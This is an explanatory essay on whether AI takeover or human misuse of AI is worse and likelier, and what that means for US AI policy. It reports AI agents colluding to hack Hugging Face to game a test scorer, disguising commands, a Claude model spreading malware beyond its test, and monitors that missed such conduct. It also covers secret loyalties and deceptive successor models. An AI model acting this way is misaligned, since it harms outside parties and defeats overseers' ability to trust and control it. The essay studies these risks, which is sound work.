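# AI takeover or human misuse of AI: whether the ranking of the two risks should decide policy on China, pausing and executive power

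## The two risks and the three policy decisions

Advanced artificial intelligence could end human self-government in two ways. AI systems might take power for themselves, which researchers call AI takeover, or a few people might use AI systems to take power over everyone else. The second outcome has several names, of which human takeover is the plainest.

People who study AI disagree about whether AI takeover or human misuse of AI would be worse, and about which is more likely. The disagreement matters most for policy in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. American officials must decide whether to race China to build the most capable systems, whether to pause building them, and how much control over AI the president should have. Ranking the two dangers would not settle all three decisions, partly because "human takeover" covers several fears, and people who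 say they fear it may want opposite policies.

### AI takeover

Both risks come from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Training these models does not always produce the aims their developers wanted. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. Much of it is mundane. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and the AI company OpenAI, lists current forms in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), including dishonesty, laziness and "reward hacking", where a model satisfies the literal wording of its instructions but not their intent. In the extreme case, AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will.

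In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Barak retells, developers build a series of models (Agent 1, Agent 2 and so on), each of which helps build and align its successor. Each new agent is more powerful than the last and possibly less trustworthy. Agent 4 is badly misaligned and uses deception to ensure that Agent 5 is even more so. By then, the people who should catch the problem are relying on the agents to help find it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, features in most accounts of how humans could quickly lose control.

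Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a more abrupt scenario in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which a single AI escapes, creates a virus, and obtains computing power and physical resources from people desperate for a cure. Barak finds the chain of agents much more realistic because it depends less on a sudden leap in ability. He does not rule out such a leap, but he expects warning signs would come first.

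### Human takeover

In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI that does what they want to gain lasting, unchecked control over a country or the world. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) gives a fictional example. It begins in 2029, when an American company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. Apex's models improve very fast, but its rivals, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. Fearing that China will overtake the US, the US government merges all American AI development into one classified project under a council of officials and company executives. Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

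By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give one company control of 60% of the country's AI computing power. The council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese victory if the president goes ahead, and the proposal fails. All of the council's AI systems run on Apex technology and are biased towards Apex, too subtly for less advanced models to detect. By 2035 the executives don't need to seize the council openly, though they could.

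In this scenario, the executives gain power without force, through a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition that someone deliberately builds into an AI system to make it serve a particular person or group. An AI-enabled coup would be faster. This is an illegitimate seizure of state power that AI makes possible by replacing the people whose help a coup used to need.

Power concentration is the process, sudden or gradual, by which AI shifts control to a few people, and human takeover is its extreme form. Hadshar thinks the process could involve power grabs, wealth so large that its owners can bypass existing institutions, and the erosion of most people's ability to understand events and act together. Each of these makes the others easier. For Hadshar, the end state is a small group making all the important decisions about the future, so even a successful coup in a powerful country would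 be only a step towards it. Human takeover is a looser term that includes the capture of a single country.

An attempted human takeover might end as an AI takeover, to the surprise of the person who started it. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI to do it, and cannot easily have other humans keep the AI in check at the same time.

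### Terrorism and gradual loss of influence

"Misuse of AI" often means something other than human takeover. A terrorist who uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon could kill a great many people, but does not end up governing anyone. Barak puts such attacks in a separate category from the concentration of power. The distinction matters in practice because a measure that reduces one risk can increase the other. Keeping the most capable models, or at least their knowledge of pathogens, away from most people is one way to prevent terrorism. But it can also make a human takeover easier, because exclusive access to the best AI would give a small group great power. Worrying more about misuse than about misalignment therefore doesn't settle whether AI should be in fewer hands or in more.

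Humans could also lose their influence without any person or AI seizing it, a process known as gradual disempowerment. Governments today have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work, pay taxes and seldom rebel. Hadshar argues that this reason would disappear if AI did most of the work and AI companies supplied most government revenue. Elections might continue but matter less and less. This process could leave every human powerless, or it could leave a few people in power, as a human takeover would.

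The arrival of very capable AI could also go badly without a takeover. Barak guesses that the most likely bad outcome is what he calls a "hot mess", in which many failures happen together with no single cause.

### Who would hold the power

In a human takeover, the main candidates to hold power are a foreign government, one's own government, and the leaders of an AI company.

In American debate, the foreign government is nearly always China's. Barak holds that a world under Chinese dominance would not be free unless China's regime changed, and wants the United States and its allies to keep their lead by building more computing and energy capacity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that if democracies decline to build the technology, they either forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. *AI and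 nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that authoritarian rule is a country's internal characteristic, and that outsiders should instead ask whether a state is aggressive beyond its borders. That is a fair correction, but it is less reassuring if AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A government's conduct among equals is weak evidence of how it would act if it had none.

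One reason to fear one's own government is that AI could replace officials who can refuse its orders. Barak imagines tax authorities staffed by AI systems that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after a government's political opponents. He adds that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive branch to adapt to AI, and so may fail to check the executive. Amodei shares the fear of one's own government. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His central demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

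Other people fear power in the hands of Amodei, or someone in his position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei, who proposes to slow the race, runs the company that is winning it. Karpf's complaint is about self-regulation and commercial motive, and he doesn't allege a plot to rule. But the remedy he wants, less power for company leaders, is also the one that Hadshar's story of Apex would suggest.

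Knowing that someone ranks human takeover above AI takeover tells us almost nothing about which policies they favour unless we also know whose takeover they fear. Consider three people who share that ranking. The first fears a takeover by the Chinese government, so she wants the United States to stay ahead and opposes any pause that China does not join. She may accept close presidential direction of the AI companies to keep that lead. The second fears a takeover by the US government and sees presidential direction of the companies as the main danger. He may also suspect that a president would use the race with China as an excuse to obtain it. The third fears a takeover by the companies and wants the government to have exactly the authority over them that the second person fears.

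### Three decisions in autumn 2026

The decision about China is how far the United States should put speed ahead of other aims to reach more capable AI first. A pause would halt the development of more capable frontier AI. It is unilateral if one country or company stops, and verified if several stop and can check one another. Pacing is a milder option that would slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Executive control is the power of a president or government, as distinct from legislatures and courts, to direct, block or use AI.

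None of these questions was new in 2026, but two developments made them urgent. The first was the pace of AI progress. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had described political institutions as far too slow for a technology that had gone in four years from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers. The second was a series of incidents that same summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into real computer systems.

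On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on the social platform X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate that isn't based on measurement.

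Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development on Saturday 12 September. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, agreed within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at lunchtime and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) wrote that the timing almost made the statements look coordinated, and warned readers to keep the companies' financial and political interests in view. Those interests are mixed, however. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, and Altman had put off selling shares to the public that year.

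President Donald Trump first responded on 13 September by blaming "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. The next day he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which the country had. He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things; ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) mentions a temporary government ban on one of the company's more advanced models. Trump had now taken a side on all three decisions by supporting the race with China, opposing a slowdown and favoring control by the president.

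Altman had drawn a different conclusion from the same competition: he wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and he asked the government for help with international coordination. On 29 September the White House instead produced a one-page accord under which six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to police themselves. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation.

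### Why the two risks can call for opposite policies

Somebody has to be able to stop a company that is about to build or release a dangerous AI system, and in practice that means a state with the authority to inspect the company's work, order a halt and punish refusal. People who fear AI takeover most will usually want that authority to be strong and quick to act. But the officials who hold it could shut down AI that their opponents rely on, keep the best models for themselves, and use those models against their critics. People who fear such misuse will want the authority to be narrow, divided among several bodies, and open to challenge in court.

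Barak describes a choice between control and distribution. Some risks are a reason to restrict who can use advanced AI and who can see how it works, while the concentration of power is a reason to spread access widely and make companies and governments more transparent. Barak thinks either extreme would end badly and prefers restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. But even a narrow restriction needs someone to enforce it, and a government that can withdraw dangerous AI models can also use that power to punish a company for disobedience.

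## Whether rule by a few people would be worse than rule by AI

People who worry about AI takeover have mostly assumed that rule by humans, even bad ones, would be better. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, disputed this in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), which compares how bad the two outcomes would be, not how likely they are. In the revised version that Forethought published, he is "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad". In *AI-enabled coups* he adds that preventing coups deserves more work even if human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it.

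### Why human rulers might be worse

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty whenever these helped them survive and reproduce, and people still benefit from selfishness when they can hide it. AI developers try to reward the opposite, mostly favoring answers that seem helpful, honest and harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more common. Developers can also watch a model constantly and read some of its reasoning, which no society can do to its members. Davidson concludes that current models already live up to human moral standards better than most humans do.

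AI systems that behave well in chat may not behave well in a position of power. Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* to some extent compares what AI systems write with what humans do, and a reader on LessWrong pointed out that people also talk more generously than they act. Chat models have had nothing to gain from selfishness, so they haven't faced the temptations that make people behave badly.

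He makes a stronger argument that people who seize power are worse than people in general. He expects them to have the "dark triad" traits of Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism and psychopathy. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long term risks from malevolent actors*, add sadism to the list and use these traits to describe Hitler, Mao and Stalin. *What is malevolence?* applies the point to whoever controls the most powerful AI, because malevolence tends to go together with gaining and keeping power.

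The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that the route to global dictatorship selects for Machiavellian and sadistic people. A commenter on his post *How to make the future better* replied that a takeover using AI might need less political manoeuvring and more technical foresight, so its leader might be no worse than average. That is possible, but a leader's willingness to rule everyone else without their consent is already a bad sign about their character.

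Some people also want others to suffer, out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange aims might kill people because they were in its way, but it would have no obvious reason to torment them. Developers will also try not to train such a motive into it. This point about suffering is the strongest part of Davidson's argument, because torment could be worse than death.

Davidson's remaining premise is about competence, which a world ruler would need to deal with threats, standoffs in which each side tries to commit itself first, and technologies that could let a small group destroy civilisation. He expects any AI able to seize power to be smart enough to avoid disastrous errors, and calls this "a very big deal". But he concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Anyone who took over with AI would have that advice, so the premise counts only against rulers who would ignore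 it. Competence also isn't reassuring in a ruler whose aims are bad.

### The selection argument

A person or AI system that seizes power is not typical of people or AI systems in general. Learning that a takeover happened should usually lower our estimate of the values of whoever took over, since those with decent values are more likely to have held back. By how much depends on how unsure we were about their values beforehand.

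Suppose that values lie on a scale where the average person scores 0, and that anyone below −1 will seize power given the chance. If human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the people below −1 score about −1.5 on average. Suppose also that we expect AI systems to be better than people, with an average score of 1, but are three times as unsure about them, with a standard deviation of 3. The AI systems below −1 then score about −2.8 on average, so an AI that takes over would typically be worse than a human who does, even though AI systems are better overall. If we were only as unsure about AI as we are about people, the AI systems below −1 would average about −1.4, slightly better than the humans. These numbers are invented, but Davidson drew a graph with the same pattern, in which wide uncertainty about AI values made the AI ruler worse.

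He gives two reasons to discount his own graph. One is that people also vary a great deal, so the worst humans may be very far from the average. The other is that bad values may not be what makes an agent seize power. An agent with good long-term goals could also want power, because power helps to achieve almost any goal. Respect for law, freedom and property restrains such an agent, as does corrigibility in an AI, which means that the AI lets people correct it or shut it down.

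If an AI took over, we would know that training for corrigibility had failed, but training for good values might still have partly worked. Some researchers think corrigibility is unnatural for a capable agent and so especially hard to instil. If they are right, a failure to instil it would be weak evidence about the AI's other values. Davidson treats an AI takeover as strong evidence that the AI is uncooperative and moderate evidence that its aims are bad. An idealistic human usurper could also claim that seizing power doesn't prove bad aims, though Davidson expects most usurpers to be self-obsessed.

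These arguments are less persuasive to people who think alignment is very hard. A capable AI waiting to take over would give whatever answers earned reward, regardless of its real aims, so developers could learn little from its good conduct in training. One reader in the LessWrong discussion holds this view and already expects any AI capable of takeover to be misaligned, so a takeover would barely change that reader's opinion of its goals. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Davidson is right if alignment turns out to be easy but wrong if it turns out to be hard. He expected it to be hard because developers were moving from human feedback towards training that rewards results.

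People therefore disagree about which ruler is worse largely because they disagree about how well alignment works. Someone who expects alignment to partly succeed can imagine an AI ruler with recognisably human values but too little restraint about taking power, while someone who expects it to fail will imagine one with no concern for people at all.

### Alien aims and extinction

Davidson doubts that an AI's aims would be alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both people and AI systems learn, so an AI would care about things humans can understand. A critic on LessWrong answered that AI systems often learn different goals from the ones their trainers intended. For example, one that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Another reader pointed out that rulers were the wrong target but still something humans understand, so the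 example doesn't show that an AI's aims would be alien. The critic accepted this but added, without strong evidence, that the unintended goals of more complex systems would probably be harder to understand.

Davidson worries about his own argument because an AI's aims could be easy to understand and still be worthless. Internet text is running out, so he expects developers to train future systems mostly on tasks that a program can score automatically, such as games, software engineering and AI research. This would reward drives that make a system productive. His examples include making progress every minute, writing well-organised code, and disliking signs that a task will finish late. An AI that ruled the world with such drives might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to anyone. He still expects some training in decency to have a lasting effect, and he suggests doing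 more of it. For example, a software agent could learn its job in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and assessors could sometimes check how it treated them.

This worry looks more serious after the break-outs of summer 2026. The models in those incidents did not behave much like the considerate assistant in Davidson's first premise, though we can't infer from this what they would do if they ruled the world.

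We have reason to expect misaligned aims to be dangerous even without a theory of what AI systems will want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that humans need very specific conditions to flourish, so most of the goals an AI might have would be bad for us. They compare the situation to learning that superintelligent aliens are on their way to Earth, which we would not consider safe even though the aliens might be friendly.

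A human ruler, by contrast, would almost certainly want some other people to exist. A LessWrong reader argued that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want involves others: love, admiration, or having everyone cower before them. A second reader replied that no human has ever held enough power to test this, and that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. This reader suggested that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he hadn't needed them, and that a ruler could replace human company with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. The first reader doubted that AI companions would satisfy most people. AI takeover still seems more likely to end in extinction, because a human usurper would need an unusual motive to kill everyone, while an indifferent AI might do so just to use the resources.

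### Whether people could ever undo it

Another advantage of a human ruler is that his subjects can hope to outlive him, and a terrible society might improve as long as people survive. Human rulers sleep, age and die. They have one body, which an assassin can reach, and their heirs are sometimes kinder. Until now they have also needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey.

AI could take away much of this hope. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how. Suppose that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It could train an AI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and put that AI in charge of a military and police force of other AI systems and robots. It would store copies of the AI in many places so that no attack could destroy them all. As the working copies learned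 and changed, it could reload the original to check that their goals had stayed the same.

The ruler might not have to die, either. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. A later ruler might choose the preferences of each new generation. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship are more likely to sincerely approve of the regime, because someone designed them to, than to secretly hate it, which is what most people picture. If they did approve, the regime wouldn't need surveillance.

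These tools would be at least as useful to an AI ruler as to a human one, since an AI doesn't age and can already copy itself. So they remove most of human rule's advantage over AI rule, without making human rule the worse of the two. The remaining advantages are that a human ruler would lack these tools at first and that he might change his mind.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the idea that AI would make dictators secure. An AI agent has no fear of punishment and no feelings a regime could exploit, so its "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. A regime that relied on it would also face a growing number of unemployed, aggrieved citizens. This is a good reason to doubt that a human takeover would last. If citizens overthrew the ruler, people might govern themselves again, but if the AI did, the human takeover would become an AI takeover. The economist Robin Hanson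 also doubts that a takeover would be permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he notes that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, though that would be too late to help the people living under it.

### Three possible rulers

Averages hide how much depends on the particular ruler, so it helps to compare specific cases.

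An AI that killed everybody quickly could be a lesser evil than a vengeful dictator who had loyal AI and never had to die. Cruelty would be this dictator's goal, so he would differ from the many rulers who, Davidson says, do harm as a means to an end and would have less reason to once they were secure and surrounded by abundance. He wouldn't have to be a sadist, either. Althaus warns in *David Althaus's Shortform* that fanatics may believe it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who might include everyone outside the faith. Even a LessWrong reader who held that almost nothing is as bad as extinction made an exception for endless torture.

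In a mild oligarchy, by contrast, the rulers might resemble the Apex executives in Hadshar's story, who want wealth, status and safety and bear nobody a grudge. With AI doing the work, they would give up almost nothing by keeping everyone else comfortable. One reader on LessWrong expects the harm done by such rulers to lessen with distance, because few power-seekers have strong wishes about what happens in other galaxies. Another objects that a ruler determined to live as long as possible would want those galaxies too, for their energy.

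The oligarchs would do less visible damage. MacAskill argues that moral progress depends on people having to defend their views in public, which they would no longer have to do. He also thinks a dictator would probably have mistaken moral views and no one with different views to bargain with. A small group might do slightly better if its members disagreed. The commenter on *How to make the future better* was unconvinced, because AI-made persuasion might ruin public argument in a free society too, and a wise ruler could deliberately create new ways to make moral progress. Still, most people would rather live under these oligarchs than under an AI whose drives came from automated tasks, because people would probably survive under the oligarchs.

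The hardest case is an AI with roughly decent aims that nobody can correct. One LessWrong reader thought humanity would be better off if a future version of Anthropic's Claude escaped from the lab to save the animals than if a typical power-hungry person got an obedient superintelligence. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* and argues that humans should voluntarily hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, because they could be wiser, faster and more virtuous than people.

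But the essay sets three conditions: there should be strong evidence that the AI has no hidden schemes, it should have a record of good decisions when little was at stake, and it should be willing to revise its values. An AI that seized power would have skipped the tests for the first two. It might revise its values, but only when it found its own reasons convincing.

An AI that is only "roughly" decent is therefore worrying. A LessWrong reader imagined a superintelligent AI deciding that the nice thing to do was to lock people up somewhere safe and drug them into eternal bliss. People could undo this if they were able to correct the AI, but otherwise it would be permanent. Having the AI ask humans for advice might not help for long either. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people can judge difficult work only because they have done similar work themselves,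 so those who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose the ability to tell good ones from bad.

### The values behind each verdict

Someone who cares most about human survival will usually prefer a human ruler, unless the AI is reliably fond of people. The selection argument gives some reason to doubt that an AI that had seized power would be.

If preventing extreme suffering matters most, rule by a few people could be worse than rule by AI. The comparison then depends on the worst each ruler might do, and the worst humans have motives for cruelty that an AI would probably lack. Even a small chance of a vengeful dictator could matter more than a much larger chance of an indifferent AI.

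The answer is less settled for people who care most about the very long future. An AI that wiped out humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation, so some future value might survive, as *The standard case for delaying AI* points out. MacAskill concludes that AI takeover is bad in the long run only if the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one. He suspects that most readers think it would be, but he also thinks that human futures vary enormously in value.

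Bentham's Bulldog estimates that a future that follows a fair compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible one, and that a future nobody steers by moral reasoning would have less than 10% of the compromise's value. On this view, even a free and democratic humanity would probably waste most of what it could achieve. An AI that thought carefully about ethics might do far better, while one that only liked finishing tasks on time might achieve almost nothing of value. The numbers are guesses, and they depend on how much happy digital minds in distant galaxies should count.

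Self-government distinguishes the two outcomes less than any other value does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI takeover could be a catastrophe even if nobody dies, partly because it could disenfranchise all humans. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, cautions that humans have not necessarily lost power just because an AI has gained a great deal of it. A decent AI might let people run much of their own lives, and so might a decent oligarch, but in both cases the freedom would last only as long as the ruler allowed it. Under either kind of rule, nearly everyone would lose any say in the most important decisions. Someone who objects mainly to that loss has little reason to ask which ruler would be worse, and much more reason to ask which is more likely.

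## How likely each kind of takeover is

Neither people using AI nor an AI system acting on its own has yet seized a country, so researchers can't calculate the chance of either from past cases. Instead, they work out what would have to happen first and look for signs that it is happening. The fullest account of these steps for a human takeover is *AI-enabled coups*, which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025.

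### What AI would change about coups

Coup plotters need other people's help, or at least their silence. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, and they want to end up with the winner, so a plotter's main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, which is why plotters capture radio stations. A tenth of an army can be enough if the other soldiers never discover that most of them would rather resist. The new rulers then need everyone else to keep working. Davidson says one military regime in Ghana gave power back after discontent spread through society.

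AI could remove a leader's need for human help by providing a workforce that obeys nobody else. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine generals buying robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival power is arming. The manufacturer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots then carry out illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective, because the ruler could replace the strikers with AI.

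A secret loyalty would defeat a different check, the inspection a cautious government makes before it trusts a system with weapons. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces most of the staff with obedient AI systems, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation designs its successors in the same way, and eventually some of them control military equipment. No other human needs to know. This route matters most for company leaders because they have no legal authority over any army. Davidson thinks 10% of the machines being loyal could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, just as a tenth of a human army can be.

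The remaining danger is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Legislatures, courts, opposition parties and rival companies can normally find lawyers, strategists and security experts about as good as those of the person they want to stop. They would lose that rough equality if only a few people could use AI that was better than any human expert. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system by 2030. The copies could plan a political campaign, design weapons without employees who might blow the whistle, or hack the state's existing military robots. They could also help with the other methods, by advising a president on how to get loyal AI into the army or by hiding an AI's secret loyalty from auditors.

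All of this depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. Loyal workforces and secret loyalties also depend on governments and armies putting AI into important positions, which might happen slowly.

### Power without a coup

A small group could also gain control without visibly breaking the law. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems run by large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates those companies like. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete to promise the most generous state handouts. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs set foreign policy, decide what to invest in, and influence what everyone else believes.

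People have bargaining power because others need their work and their taxes, and in this scenario that check disappears. Hadshar compares the result to autocracies that live on oil revenue. AI would also let people turn money into power faster. A billionaire who wants a huge workforce today has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do the job and organise them, and very large organisations become inefficient. A workforce of AI copies would have few of these limits, as long as its owner could buy enough computing power.

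Almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including many people who are now powerful, so they might unite against it. Hadshar accepts that this is a strong objection, but replies that change could be too fast for institutions to respond, that people might not understand what was happening, that wars or unemployment could distract them, and that rising investment returns could buy off those best placed to resist. These are good reasons to think resistance could fail, but we can't infer from them how often it would. She also said that if AI stopped improving at its level of December 2025, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, of a kind that has happened before.

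### What an AI takeover requires

An AI takeover has to begin with a failure of training. Developers would have to produce systems with unintended aims that last beyond a single task and are easier to achieve with power. The systems would then need to avoid detection, or at least shutdown, while they gained access to more computers. Copies would have to cooperate, and newer models would have to join them instead of exposing them.

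Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how an AI company might hand more and more of its work to its AI agents until a "rogue swarm" controls the company and the development of future models (quoted in Steckler, 2026, *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*). By then governments and armies may depend entirely on these systems, which could use that position to seize power by force.

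The table sets these steps beside those of a human takeover.

| | Human takeover | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can replace or outwit the people who would resist | The same |
| Motive | Someone with access to the AI wants unchecked power | Training accidentally produces lasting aims that power would serve |
| Obedience | The AI obeys that person even against the law | The AI stops obeying anyone, and its copies cooperate |
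| Secrecy | Essential for a secret loyalty, but a popular leader might act openly | Essential until humans can no longer shut the AI down |
| Starting position | The leader may already command an army or run an AI company | The AI has no legal authority and must acquire access |
| Last obstacle | Courts, legislatures, soldiers and rivals | Any humans who can still cut off its power or computers |

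More capable AI makes both kinds of takeover easier, so we can't tell which is likelier from faster progress alone. The ranking depends more on motive and obedience. We know from history that some people want unlimited power, but researchers still dispute whether training would give an AI the same desire. An AI that reliably does what it is told is less likely to take over, but it is also a more dependable tool for a would-be dictator.

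### Evidence from misbehaving models

The largest known incident happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skill. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, which was impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

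For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, hoping to trick it into passing them. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the rules and unethical, but joined anyway. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised commands as other commands, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests.

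This is evidence for some of the steps in an AI takeover. Separate agents cooperated on a large scale, broke into another company's systems and tampered with records, although nobody had asked them to. But they did this to get a passing score, and the investigators saw no reasoning about deceiving humans, as opposed to the scorer. Someone who fears takeover can reply that the same techniques would work on human reviewers if an agent had a reason to use them.

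The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training produced their behaviour. They also had to rely heavily on the model GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of it made up about 5% of the agents involved. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of those systems to enter a security company's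 database.

The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether this belief explained its behaviour, researchers restarted it from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but they always said first that they thought the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in the real world.

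Anthropic found no cooperation between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also searched about 481 million other transcripts and found no other case as severe. These findings are evidence against the idea that Claude was already plotting to take power, but Anthropic built the models and used Claude for part of the search. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

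In the long run, the failures to detect misconduct are more worrying than the break-ins. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misconduct this serious. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. For now, AI systems leave plenty of evidence. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) finds them relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, but warns developers not to trust records that a hostile AI could have altered.

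Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tried to assess the overall danger. The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment. It rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out.

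In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

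Reassurance of this kind doesn't last, because each new model is more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to the company's data, again found that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning that AI was speeding up AI research. The low rating for those models is therefore a poor guide to the chance of takeover over the next ten years.

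### Evidence from politics

The evidence on human takeover comes mostly from history, because no experiment can test whether a president would misuse an obedient army. History gives strong evidence of people's motives for seizing power, but only weak evidence of what AI would change.

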